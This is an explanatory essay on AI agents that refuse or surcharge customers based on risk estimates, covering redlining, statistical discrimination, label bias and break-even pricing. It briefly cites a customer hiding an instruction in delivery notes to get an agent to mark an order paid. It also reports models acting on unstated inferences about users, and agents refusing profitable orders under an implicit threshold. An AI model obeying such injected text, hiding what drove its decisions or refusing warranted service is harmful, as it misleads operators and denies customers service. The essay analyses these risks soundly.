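# When an AI agent may refuse a customer or charge more because of its own risk estimate

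## What risk-based refusal and surcharging are

Businesses have long turned away customers they expect to lose money on, or charged them more. A lender declines an applicant, a car insurer raises a young driver's premium, or a taxi driver avoids a street. AI agents can now do the same. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as accepting an order, quoting a price or dispatching a car. Its operator is the business or person that deploys it and bears most of its losses. The agent acts on a risk estimate, which is a stated or implicit probability that serving a customer will cause a loss or harm. A refusal is a decision not to serve, including cancelling after acceptance and excluding an area from service. A surcharge is a higher price, deposit or premium that the agent sets because of the estimate.

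*From Chats to Markets* (2026), which introduces a test environment for agents that haggle over prices, notes that autonomous negotiation systems already operate on a large scale and warns that they could amplify price discrimination.

### One order, five responses

An online shop's delivery agent might receive an order from a first-time customer in an area with more thefts than average. The agent has the address, the basket, the payment method and the area's theft record, but almost no information about the customer. It has roughly five ways to respond.

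| Response | What the agent does | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Serve | Ships on the usual terms | The operator, if the parcel disappears; the courier, if someone robs them |
| Verify, or ask for prepayment | Wants an ID check, a confirmed phone number or money up front | The customer, in time, privacy and cash; people without the right card or document drop out |
| Change the terms | Delivers only by day, to a locker, or through a slower carrier | The customer, who pays the same for less |
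| Surcharge | Adds a fee or a deposit | Every customer the agent flags, including those who would have caused no loss |
| Refuse | Declines, cancels later, or drops the area | The customer, who goes without or shops elsewhere; the operator, which loses the profit on good orders |

If the agent serves the customer on the usual terms, the operator bears any financial loss and can spread it over everyone who buys. The other four responses shift some of the burden to this one customer before anything has gone wrong. A customer who is refused or surcharged but would have caused no loss is a false positive. In the delivery case, the thief is often someone other than the customer, so the person who pays the surcharge may also be the one whose parcels are stolen.

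Changing a customer's terms can come close to a refusal. In *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8*, the DC Office of the Attorney General alleges that in June 2022 Amazon stopped sending its own trucks to two ZIP codes in Washington, DC, and left those deliveries to UPS and the Postal Service. In 2021, more than 72% of packages there for members of Prime, Amazon's paid subscription, arrived within two days of checkout. In 2023, about a quarter did, while the figure for the whole District rose above 74%. About 48,000 members in the two ZIP codes still paid the full $139 a year. When members complained, according to the suit, Amazon's representatives told them the slow deliveries were "never on purpose".

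The attorney general, Brian Schwalb, accepted that Amazon "has every right to make operational changes" but objected that it had hidden them. *DC AG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026) reprints his announcement of the settlement that October, which said that Amazon would pay $7.25 million in refunds and $1 million in penalties and had ended the exclusion in April. The settlement allows future exclusions, with safeguards so that customers can make informed decisions about their memberships.

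According to the attorney general, Amazon decided internally to exclude two ZIP codes. An AI delivery agent that is told to keep losses down and picks a carrier for each order could slow deliveries to the same areas without anyone deciding to exclude them, so nobody would know there was something to disclose.

### Whose risk it is

The delivery agent's "risk" can mean several things, which call for different evidence and remedies. The operator could suffer a loss from a stolen parcel, a forged card or an unpaid bill. The courier or a bystander could be physically harmed. The agent itself could also be harmed or manipulated. For example, a customer might hide an instruction in the delivery notes telling the agent to mark the order as paid, or might talk it into a contract with a loophole. *From Chats to Markets* reports that current models held up reasonably well against obvious contract tricks,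 but it recommends more systematic tests against attackers who adapt.

Self-protection covers losses to the operator, its workers and the agent. Workers are included, even though the injury is theirs, because the operator sends them out and is responsible for their safety. Self-protection does not include protecting the customer or third parties. An agent that refuses to sell someone a large quantity of poison may be trying to protect the neighbours, and the case for that refusal does not depend on whether the sale would lose the operator money.

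These dangers are easy to confuse. Amazon's stated reason for the exclusion was driver safety, not lost parcels. *Lawsuit*, an Associated Press report (Hadero, 2024), quotes the company's spokesperson on "specific and targeted acts against drivers" and on driver safety as the "sole reason" for the change. Driver safety was also the issue when the pizza chain Domino's and the US Justice Department agreed on rules for limiting deliveries. Prepayment does little to protect drivers, since a customer who has paid in full may still live on a street where someone robs the driver. A locker might help the driver, but it does nothing against a stolen card. The useful evidence of manipulation is what the customer types, and the address is close to worthless for detecting it.

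The crime figures gave Amazon some support. NBC New York reported that the police districts covering the two ZIP codes record more violent crime than the District overall, and that carjackers had taken an Amazon van near one of them in 2023. It also reported an armed carjacking of an Amazon driver miles away, a few blocks from the vice president's residence. Two incidents are too few to establish crime rates. The area average may well have been right, but Amazon could not use it to tell one resident from another.

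### Redlining, and discrimination without hostility

Redlining originally meant denying people credit because of where they lived, even if they personally qualified. Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* traces the federal version to the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured mortgages and from 1934 avoided neighbourhoods where Black people lived or might move in, on the theory that property there would lose value. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 outlawed racially motivated redlining. The word has since come to mean refusing service to a whole area or offering it worse service, historically in areas where minorities live.

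The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) disputes the popular account that blames redlining on the red-shaded maps of another agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC). It draws on more than 16,000 digitised loans from three cities. The HOLC had a mandate to rescue struggling borrowers, and it lent to Black homeowners largely in proportion to their share of all homeowners. The FHA had a mandate to insure only "economically sound" loans, and its staff took that as a reason to stay out of core urban neighbourhoods. In Baltimore, the paper found only 25 Black households with FHA-insured loans between 1935 and 1940, compared with hundreds of HOLC loans to Black borrowers.

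An operator's instruction to avoid losses is the same kind of mandate as the FHA's, and it gives an agent the same latitude in interpreting it. But the FHA's 1938 manual warned openly of "infiltration of inharmonious racial groups", so its officials had race in mind from the start. An agent could produce a similar map without any such belief.

Economists have a theory for each case, and *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) treats these two theories as the traditional starting point. The theory of taste-based discrimination comes from Gary Becker. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) describes his "taste for discrimination" as an aversion to contact with another race. A courier with that taste skips a street because he dislikes the people who live there, even though he gives up the delivery fee.

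Statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973) set out, needs no dislike. The decision-maker lacks information about the individual and fills the gap with the average of a group. In a simple version of Phelps's model the estimate is a weighted sum:

estimate = w × (evidence about this customer) + (1 − w) × (average for the customer's group)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the reliability of the individual evidence. For a customer with no history it is close to zero, so the delivery agent's estimate is roughly the area's average. Suppose that average is accurate, and three orders in a hundred from the area end in a loss, compared with one in a hundred elsewhere. If the agent refuses the whole area, 97 of every 100 orders it turns down would not have ended in a loss. Arrow added that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling, because workers whom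 employers expect to be unskilled have less reason to train.

One reason to decide this way, according to the National Research Council, is the cost of getting more information. A customer's own assurance is weak evidence because a dishonest customer can give it just as easily, so decision-makers look for signals that are hard to fake. This is the best argument for the second row of the table. Verification provides evidence about the individual and raises w, while a surcharge does neither.

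The Council uses the term only for beliefs that match the actual distributions, and considers beliefs based on stereotypes no different from plain prejudice. It adds that discrimination based on accurate beliefs is also illegal in settings such as hiring, however economically rational it may seem. In a letter quoted by Quartz, the economist William Spriggs writes that to Black economists the concept is "a constant micro-aggression" and "a model that makes no sense". Some researchers see it as a way to excuse racist attitudes. The objection is strongest where nobody has checked the averages, and an operator that uses statistics to justify its decisions should at least be able to produce them. Even accurate figures would not settle whether the 97 should pay for the three.

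Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, from disparate impact, which means that a neutral rule falls more heavily on a protected group, whatever its intent. The use of a proxy, a neutral-looking input that carries information about the trait, falls between the two. *Private Again* (2026), a legal article, argues that the discrimination relevant to civil rights law in modern commerce is mainly statistical and relies on proxies such as ZIP codes. An address is an especially hard proxy to remove because the courier needs it to make the delivery.

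The same map of refusals can raise a question of disparate treatment or disparate impact, depending on the reason for the refusals. In enforcing fair-lending law, the Federal Reserve Board classes redlining as disparate treatment because it defines redlining as a lender acting on the race or another protected trait of an area's residents. A rule based only on theft counts would instead raise a question of disparate impact. Hadero reported that the two Washington ZIP codes are predominantly Black, and Amazon called any suggestion of discrimination "categorically false". The District sued for deception under consumer-protection law and then settled, so the case produced no ruling on whether the exclusion was discriminatory.

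### What changes when an AI agent decides

Couriers differ in how risky they think a street is, so when one refuses an order, another may take it. An AI agent applies a single policy to every order, and if rival shops build their agents on the same model, a customer wrongly flagged as risky by one may be wrongly flagged by all of them. These errors are harder to catch because an agent can settle thousands of orders while a manager reads one. Human review therefore mostly happens afterwards and on a sample.

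An agent built on a language model may also leave no risk estimate to review. Conventional fraud or credit software produces a score that an auditor can ask for, but an agent can read an order and name a fee without producing one. The test scenarios in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) have this form. In one, a typhoon warning raises demand and the agent sets the delivery fee for the affected zone under a legal price ceiling. In another, the agent decides whether to charge different prices to users with a history of using discount codes. Both tasks end in a pricing decision, and neither requires the agent to write down a probability.

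*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) tests merchant agents that choose a product variant and a margin for each customer based on the results of past auctions. The researchers acknowledge that this resembles personalised price discrimination, which they call ethically and legally fraught when it tracks race, location or income. They deliberately left identity features out of the benchmark, so their results concern pricing skill and don't show what the same agents would do with a customer's postcode.

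AI agents may improve on human decisions in some ways. Resentment from earlier interactions doesn't affect an agent's decisions, and its operator can change the policy everywhere in an afternoon. Outsiders can also test the policy directly, which is hard with human dispatchers because they won't handle the same order a thousand times. The basic tool is the paired test, an audit that sends requests identical except for one trait and compares the responses.

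In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) extended that idea to sets of six. They gave each synthetic profile for hiring, lending or medical triage six names that suggested different combinations of race and gender. They look at decisions because a model can answer questions about race even-handedly and still act unevenly. Across 7,909 decisions by four models, only one effect remained after their corrections. It was small and appeared only in hiring, where names suggesting white men scored lowest, the reverse of the usual direction. The researchers decline to generalise from it. Each decision was a single model call with no real action behind it, and the study did not test the effect of place, so the delivery case is still untested.

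The same study shows that a single policy can still give identical customers different answers, because a model can score the same profile differently from one call to the next. An earlier draft of the study mistakenly reported this noise as substantial bias. It compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two runs, but that spread is about 2.25 times as large as the difference even when names have no effect.

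Customers may soon use agents too. *Private Again* argues that a buyer's agent could withhold everything that identifies the buyer, leaving sellers without the information they need to discriminate. A lender, for example, cannot price a loan by ZIP code without knowing where the applicant lives. The article's subtitle acknowledges that proof of discrimination would disappear too. The scheme works poorly for deliveries, which require an address. And when a buyer has no name or history, w is zero, so the seller's agent can rely only on averages and may well charge more as a result.

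## How an agent estimates the risk a customer poses

An agent with no information about a customer uses an average, so its estimate depends heavily on what the operator chose to average. The estimate requires an outcome to predict, a set of inputs, and a way to weigh the customer's own record against the figures for similar people. A careful operator will also want to know how far off the estimate could be. Mistakes in the recorded outcomes are the hardest to find, because the model treats the operator's records as correct.

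### What counts as a bad outcome

The delivery agent is supposed to predict thefts, but its operator has no list of them, only refund requests, police reports, or the claims its insurer paid. Some customers never request a refund, and some requests are false. A theft appears in police reports only if the victim calls and an officer writes it down. An insurer pays nothing for losses below the deductible, so small thefts may never appear among paid claims. These gaps would matter less if they were the same everywhere, because every area's figure would then be wrong by the same factor.

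The share of crimes that victims report to police varies by place. *Reporting to Police by Type of Crime and Location of Residence, 2020–2023* (Wang and Thompson, 2025) uses a US survey that asks people about crimes whether or not they called the police. The survey category closest to parcel theft is "other theft", in which someone takes property without contact with the victim. Urban victims reported 20% of these thefts, suburban victims 28% and rural victims 31%. For robbery, the urban rate was higher than the suburban one, at 63% compared with 49%. If a city district and a suburb had identical true rates of both crimes, an agent working from police reports would wrongly rate the city safer for parcels and more dangerous for couriers.

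Flawed data doesn't always make the inner city look riskier than it is. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* puts property crime at 181.6 incidents per 1,000 urban households and 96.1 per 1,000 suburban ones, a ratio of about 1.9. If victims reported property crime at the 2020–2023 rates, police would hear of roughly 46 of the urban incidents and 31 of the suburban ones, a ratio of about 1.5. These are national averages, so they don't show how any two neighbourhoods compare.

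In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey that asked residents of its 19 urban districts whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. They then gave only the reported crimes to a model of the kind police use to predict hot spots. Some predicted hot spots moved from districts with high crime and low reporting to districts with high or medium crime and higher reporting. Because the crimes are simulated, the result shows how the error can arise, but not how large it is in a real city. The researchers also reviewed US studies and found no simple rule for correcting the error. Victims in poor neighbourhoods don't consistently report less, and in one study Black victims of Black offenders reported assaults more often than victims in any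 other racial pairing.

Complaints have the same problem. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) measures it using incidents such as damaged street trees, which several residents often report separately. The first report shows that the incident exists, and the rate of later reports shows how readily people there complain. If reports arrive at a rate of λ per day, the average wait for the first one is 1/λ days. Residents of downtown Manhattan reported at three times the rate of residents of Queens, even after adjustment for incident type.

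That method won't work for stolen parcels, because each theft produces at most one complaint. But people have more reason to report a missing parcel than a fallen branch, since they can get a refund, so complaint rates may differ less between areas. An operator could find out by asking a random sample of customers whether their last parcel arrived.

An easier check is to look for oddities in the records. In *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026) divided Mexico City into 1,058 small areas and used more than 1.8 million crime records to flag areas whose reporting patterns differed from those of otherwise similar areas. They treat a flag only as a reason to investigate, since crime records alone can't show whether an area has little crime or little reporting.

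Adding inputs to a model doesn't correct for a badly chosen outcome, and it can make the estimate worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) studies models that predict arrests when the goal is to predict crime, a mismatch called label bias. Suppose two men have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so he has probably committed fewer than the other man. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, he is also less likely to offend again, even though he is more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise his score when it should lower it.

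Their rule is to drop an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it correlates with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. An operator can calculate the first correlation but has to make assumptions about the second, because it has no record of the true outcome. The researchers had real arrest data for 25,918 cases, but they too had no record of actual offending and had to simulate it.

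Under this rule, including an address helps when the neighbourhood strongly affects the true outcome. Parcel theft is probably such a case, because thieves work particular streets. The case for using an address to predict whether a card is stolen is weaker. Some outcomes also avoid label bias. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), a critique of mathematical definitions of fairness, points out that a missed payment is exactly the event a lender wants to predict. By the same reasoning, a shop can forecast its refund bill from its refund records, as long as it doesn't present the result as a neighbourhood's crime rate.

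### Combining an area average with a customer's record

Once the operator has an outcome, the agent needs to combine the area's rate with whatever it knows about the customer. A common formula is:

estimate = (strength × area rate + incidents) / (strength + orders)

Here "orders" is the number of orders the customer has placed, and "incidents" is how many of them ended in a loss. The strength is how many orders' worth of evidence the area rate counts as. Suppose the area rate is 6% and the strength is 50. A new customer scores (50 × 0.06 + 0) / 50, which is 6%. After 20 orders without a loss, the score is 3/70, or about 4.3%. A new customer from an area with a 2% rate starts at 2%.

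| Customer's record | Score in the 6% area | Score in the 2% area |
|---|---|---|
| No orders | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| 20 orders, no losses | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| 20 orders, one loss | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| 100 orders, no losses | 2.0% | 0.7% |

The customer in the 6% area needs 100 clean orders to reach the score that the customer in the 2% area started with. At one order a week, that takes almost two years. After 20 orders, a customer in the 2% area with one loss still scores better than a customer in the 6% area with none.

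The pace is slow, even though that looks harsh, because 20 clean orders are weak evidence of lower risk. A customer whose true risk is 6% per order has about a 29% chance of getting through 20 orders without a loss. The same customer has only about a 0.2% chance of getting through 100, so 100 clean orders are strong evidence. If the area rates are accurate and the strength is right, ignoring the area would make the predictions worse.

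The formula is the weighted sum from Phelps's model of statistical discrimination, with w = orders / (strength + orders). With a strength of 50, w after 20 orders is 20/70, or about 0.29. Insurers have long used the same idea, which they call credibility theory. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter in an open actuarial textbook by OpenActTexts, describes it as a way to make estimates more stable and accurate by combining one policyholder's experience with other data. *Credibility* (Mahler and Dean, 2018) describes it as a set of tools for dealing with randomness in the data behind a prediction.

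The operator should base the strength on how much customers in the same area really differ. The standard model assumes that customers' true rates follow a beta distribution, so a strength of 50 around a 6% average means those rates have a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points. If a few addresses account for most of the thefts, customers differ more and the strength should be lower. At a strength of 10, the same 20 clean orders would bring the score down to 2%. If the operator sets the strength too high, customers' scores stay close to the area average even after their own records should outweigh it. An auditor can find this error because the strength is a number in the software.

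The customer's record also grows only when the agent accepts an order. Someone it refuses at 6% stays at 6%.

### Calibration and thin records

A score is calibrated if losses happen as often as it predicts, so 6% of the orders that the agent scores at 6% should end in a loss. Without calibration, the operator can't compare the expected loss on an order with the profit. But a score can easily be calibrated without separating riskier orders from safer ones. Suppose two areas place the same number of orders, with true loss rates of 6% and 2%, and the agent scores every order at 4%. Overall, 4% of the orders end in a loss, so the score is calibrated, even though it is too low for the first area and too high for the second.

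*Fair Spatial Indexing* (2023), which proposes a way to draw neighbourhood boundaries for such models, therefore asks for calibration within each neighbourhood:

P(loss | score = r, neighbourhood = N) = r, for every score r and every neighbourhood N

A lender can use even a calibrated score for redlining. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants and scores everyone by ZIP code alone, ignoring the other information it has. If Black and white applicants in the same ZIP code default at similar rates, the score is calibrated for both races. But if Black applicants mostly live where default rates are high, the bank can use the score to reject nearly all of them, including creditworthy people whose loans would have been profitable. An agent that gives every new customer the average score for their area is using the same kind of score, even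 if it has no intent to discriminate.

Such a score is imprecise, and the formula can be used to measure how imprecise. A new customer in the 6% area scores 6%, and so does an established customer with 200 orders and 12 losses, since (3 + 12) / 250 is also 6%. But the standard deviation is about 3.3 percentage points for the new customer and 1.5 for the established one. An agent that passes on only the 6% leaves out this difference, which matters because an ID check might change the agent's view of the new customer a good deal but would probably add little for the established one.

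The best evidence on thin records comes from credit. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked credit reports for 50 million US consumers to data on their mortgages and social background. They tested how well a widely used credit score predicted default among mortgage applicants. Rejected applicants had no new mortgage to default on, so the researchers checked whether these applicants fell behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. Their main measure, the AUC, is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter; random guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

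Thin credit files, past defaults and a narrow mix of loans together explained about half of the gap in accuracy. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. The researchers trained separate models for each group, then gave the groups equal weight in training, but the gap barely changed.

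This makes a newer model less likely to solve the problem and strengthens the case for verification. In Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, scores that were equally precise for each group would cut the gaps in approval rates between groups by up to half. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) gives an extreme example in which a lender with a calibrated score and a single cut-off approves every qualified person in one group and nobody in another, although half of the second group are qualified.

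Noise in a risk score can also look like bias. Blattner and Nelson found that people with the same score defaulted at different rates depending on their group, which many would take as evidence of a skewed score. Their simulations produced the same pattern from noise alone, as long as the groups' underlying default rates differed. The percentages from mortgages don't transfer to deliveries, where an agent may have seen only one order from a customer or none, so the lack of information is, if anything, worse.

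### Inputs that stand in for a protected trait

Deleting race, sex and other protected traits from a model's inputs often doesn't keep them from affecting its risk estimates. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) explains that a predictive model uses whatever correlates with the outcome. If a trait carries information about losses that the other inputs don't measure directly, the model recovers that information from inputs that correlate with the trait. *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020) gives an example from car insurance, in which shopping at a men's clothing store can help predict claims because it indicates the driver's sex. If the insurer removes the store from the data, the model can use a less obvious proxy. An article in the Stanford Law Review adds that models build their own categories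 from hundreds or thousands of data features, and that these categories can closely match race or sex without naming either.

Prince and Schwarcz call a disparate impact "proxy discrimination" only if the practice is useful at least partly because of that impact. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic tests for cancer risk. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of cancer, so it is a proxy for genetic information. Most of the customers who pay the higher price are Black, but race is probably not why membership predicts claims, so the insurer is probably not proxy discriminating by race.

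An operator can test whether an input is a proxy for a trait such as race by adding the trait to the model and checking whether the input still predicts losses. If a delivery address predicts theft equally well once the model includes residents' race, the address isn't working as a proxy for race, though the operator still has a disparate impact to justify. If the address loses most of its predictive power, it was working as a proxy. Race might predict theft here only because Black customers in that city more often live in buildings without a locked lobby. The operator could then record which buildings have one, so that the model relies less on the proxy. Prince and Schwarcz consider collecting more data of this kind a potentially effective remedy.

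They also propose models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted inputs. One way is to include the trait when fitting the model, so that the other inputs don't absorb its effect, and then use the trait's average value for everyone when scoring. The operator must therefore collect data on the trait even though it doesn't want to score customers by it.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argues for using protected traits openly when they improve accuracy. Its example is COMPAS, a score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than half of the women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A score that ignores sex therefore overstates women's risk, and a court relying on it would detain women who were safer than some of the men it released. The objection is that anti-discrimination law sometimes deliberately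 forbids accurate distinctions, for instance so that people with a genetic risk share its cost with everyone else, so better accuracy isn't enough to justify using a trait. Adding the trait also corrects for skewed inputs only if the operator has measured the outcome properly, so it wouldn't fix a model trained on uneven police reports.

The influence of proxies varies in practice. Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination by AI "virtually inevitable", but only when a forbidden trait provides information that the permitted data can't capture more directly. Blattner and Nelson found that adding group membership to their models of loan default barely improved accuracy, and they cite earlier work in which the usual credit variables did not act as proxies for race. Those variables describe how people handled past loans. I would not assume these findings apply to ZIP codes or browsing histories,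 which reveal much less about how someone pays and much more about who they are.

### The estimate inside a language model

Everything so far assumes that the agent's software calculates a score. A language model that produces no score may still infer something about the customer that affects its decision.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, studied what three small open models infer about 13 user attributes, including gender, income, emotional state and whether the user means well. They define a model's "belief" as the probabilities it gives to the possible answers when asked about the user, which may be wrong about the person. In the one model they tested for refusals, the belief about the user's intent affected whether the model refused the same request. The content of the request also mattered, and beliefs about gender had no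 comparable effect.

The models also had a default estimate of the user, something like an area average. They typically inferred a user who was male, European, middle-income and well-meaning, though only the last inference had high confidence. The researchers think the conversations they used probably shaped this default. The study shows that a refusal can depend on an estimate of the person that doesn't appear in the output. But it covered harmful requests, not purchases, so it doesn't establish that a shop's agent would refuse an order because of a customer's tone.

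An auditor can check which outcome an explicit score predicts, recalculate the score with a different strength, and compare it with later losses. An operator can also ask a language model for a percentage, but the model may not have used that percentage in its decision. Holmov and colleagues cite research in which frontier models changed their behaviour according to who they inferred the user was, and rarely mentioned doing so.

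Stating a customer's traits in a test message may not reproduce the effect of traits the agent infers from conversation. When Holmov and colleagues trained detectors on messages in which users announced their traits, the detectors worked almost perfectly on similar messages but poorly on what the models had inferred from natural conversations. An operator can have separate software calculate the risk score and instruct the agent to use only that score, but the agent still has to read the customer's messages, which can influence what it does.

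## How an estimate becomes a refusal or a surcharge

To decide whether to accept an order with an estimated risk of 6%, a delivery agent also needs to know how much the operator earns when an order goes well and how much it loses when one doesn't.

### The operator's break-even point

Call the profit on a good order m, the loss on a bad one L, and the probability of a loss p. Serving the customer pays, on average, when

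(1 − p) × m > p × L

or, rearranged, when p < m / (m + L).

Suppose the shop makes $4 on a good order and loses $80 when a parcel disappears. The threshold is 4/84, or 4.76%. A new customer from the 6% area has an estimated risk above it. Her order brings an expected profit of 0.94 × $4 = $3.76 and an expected loss of 0.06 × $80 = $4.80, so the shop loses $1.04 on average. On an order from a new customer in the 2% area, the shop earns $2.32 on average.

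To break even on average, the shop needs a surcharge of p × L / (1 − p) − m, or about $1.11 when p is 6%. This assumes that the shop refunds the surcharge with the rest of the payment when a parcel disappears. If it kept the surcharge either way, $1.04 would be enough.

The threshold depends heavily on the profit margin. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) applies the same rule to a hypothetical bank that makes money as long as at least 70% of its loans are repaid, so it can accept a default risk of up to 30%. The shop can accept a risk of less than 5%, because one lost parcel wipes out the profit on 20 good orders.

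An agent built on a language model may apply a threshold that nobody chose. If its instructions mention losses but not missed sales, m is effectively zero, and the cautious response to any risk is to refuse. An auditor can infer from the agent's decisions how heavily it weighs losses against missed profits. If it starts refusing at a 2% risk, it is treating a loss as 49 times as bad as a missed profit, although the true ratio for this shop is 20.

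The rule assumes that every loss is the same size, that the estimate is right, and that the operator is large enough for good and bad luck to average out. It also assumes that each order is the last the customer will place, which matters a good deal.

### Counting the customer

The operator's calculation leaves out the customer's benefit. Suppose the delivery leaves an honest customer $6 better off, after paying the price, than her next-best option would. If we count her gain along with the operator's, a good order produces $10 and a bad one still costs $80, so the threshold rises to 10/90, or about 11.1%.

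| Risk | Operator's average result | Customer's average gain | Both together | Break-even surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +$2.32 | $5.88 | +$8.20 | None needed |
| 6% | −$1.04 | $5.64 | +$4.60 | $1.11 |
| 10% | −$4.40 | $5.40 | +$1.00 | $4.89 |
| 14% | −$7.76 | $5.16 | −$2.60 | $9.02 |

When the risk is between 4.76% and 11.1%, an agent that protects only its operator refuses orders worth making. This gap is also the best argument for surcharges. The break-even surcharge reaches $6, the customer's entire gain, at 11.1%, so in this example a surcharge could allow every order in the gap to go ahead. But at 10%, an honest customer would pay $4.89 of her $6 gain to cover thefts she had nothing to do with. The operator could instead spread the cost over all customers. If one order in 20 came from the 6% area, that would add about five cents to each order, but a rival could undercut the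 shop by not serving the area.

The $6 is the least reliable number here because it depends on the customer's alternatives. If another shop delivers at the same price, she gains almost nothing from this one, and the two thresholds are nearly equal. If every shop's agent uses the same model and refuses her, the delivery may be worth far more than $6 to her. A stolen parcel may also cause her trouble even after a refund, and if she would pay $10 to avoid that trouble, the two-sided threshold falls to 10%. The calculation leaves out whatever a thief gains, and it treats a dollar as worth the same to a poor customer and a large company.

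A loan can leave the borrower worse off. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a borrower whose credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. If repayment adds 50 points and default takes away 150, borrowing raises her expected score only when her default risk is below 25%. The hypothetical bank that tolerates 30% would therefore also lend to people with risks between 25% and 30%, whose scores would fall on average. Liu and colleagues show that forcing a lender to approve two groups at equal rates can lower the disadvantaged group's average score. They suggest instead lending to more of that group than a profit-maximising bank would, but only to people likely to benefit. A shop deciding whether to refund a missing parcel has less reason to worry that approval will harm the customer.

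### When the loss is an injury

Suppose each delivery in an area carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of a serious injury to the courier, and such an injury costs the operator $500,000 in treatment, compensation and lost work. That adds $5 to the expected cost of every order, more than the $4 profit. The agent would refuse to deliver there even if no parcel had ever disappeared.

Even this understates the harm, because the courier's pain and fear don't appear in the operator's accounts. Putting a dollar figure on them would raise the cost, but the two-sided sum would still be misleading, because it would weigh the customer's $6 against an injury to someone who gets none of that money. A surcharge doesn't fix this unless it pays for a second person in the van or goes to a courier who is free to decline. Otherwise it compensates the operator and leaves the street as dangerous as before. Delivering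 during the day or to a locker reduces the danger itself.

Injury is therefore a stronger reason to refuse than theft, but the risk is much harder to show. An area with 10,000 deliveries a year would average one such injury a decade, so the operator could hardly distinguish it from a perfectly safe area using its own records. An agent that refuses a delivery for the courier's safety will usually rely on general crime figures, most of which describe crimes against people other than couriers.

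### Why refuse instead of charging more

A shop may refuse a customer even when a surcharge of $1.11 would cover the risk. One reason is a price cap, set by a law, a platform's rules or the operator's own promise of a flat delivery fee. With surcharges capped at $1, the shop can serve customers up to a risk of 5/85, or 5.88%, which is just below the new customer's 6%. A cap meant to protect risky customers from high prices can therefore leave some of them with no service.

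Economists long used legal caps on interest rates to explain why banks turn away people who would gladly pay more. Stiglitz and Weiss (1981), in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, showed that a lender may turn them away even without a cap, because a higher rate can change who applies. A higher rate matters more to borrowers who expect to repay than to those who doubt they will, so the safe borrowers leave first. Economists call this adverse selection.

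The same thing can happen to the shop. Suppose that of 100 orders from the 6% area, six come from people who plan to claim that the parcel never arrived. They will accept any surcharge because they expect a refund. Of the 94 honest customers, half will pay up to $1 extra and half up to $6 before shopping elsewhere.

| Surcharge | Honest orders | Fraudulent orders | Loss rate | Operator's result |
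|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 6 | 6.0% | −$104 |
| $1.00 | 94 | 6 | 6.0% | −$10 |
| $1.11 | 47 | 6 | 11.3% | −$240 |
| $6.00 | 47 | 6 | 11.3% | −$10 |

The surcharge that should have let the shop break even produces the largest loss in the table. Every other surcharge also loses money, so an agent considering only profit would refuse all 100.

This depends on the customer being the source of the risk. If strangers steal the parcels from doorsteps, the customers who leave over a surcharge are no safer to sell to than those who stay. With half the customers gone, the shop would have about 47 good orders and three thefts, and it would still break even with a $1.11 surcharge. So adverse selection is a good reason not to raise prices in response to fraud, but a poor reason not to raise them in response to doorstep theft. An operator can check which case it faces by raising the surcharge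 slightly and seeing whether the loss rate changes.

Stiglitz and Weiss describe a second effect, in which a higher price changes what customers do. Suppose a firm borrows $100 and can choose between two projects. The safe one pays $150 with a probability of 90%, and the risky one pays $174 with a probability of 50%. If the project fails, it pays nothing and the firm repays nothing. If the firm owes $115, it earns more on average from the safe project ($31.50 against $29.50), and the lender gets back $103.50 on average. If it owes $130, it earns more from the risky project ($22 against $18), and the lender gets back only $65 on average. The effect matters for an agent that lends money or rents out cars, but much less for one that delivers parcels, because the customer has few choices left to make after paying.

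Deposits have a similar weakness. In Stiglitz and Weiss's model, more collateral raises the bank's expected return from any given borrower, but it can also drive away poorer, more cautious borrowers and leave wealthier ones who take more risks. A deposit likewise tests whether a customer has spare cash, and someone using a stolen card can charge the deposit to that card.

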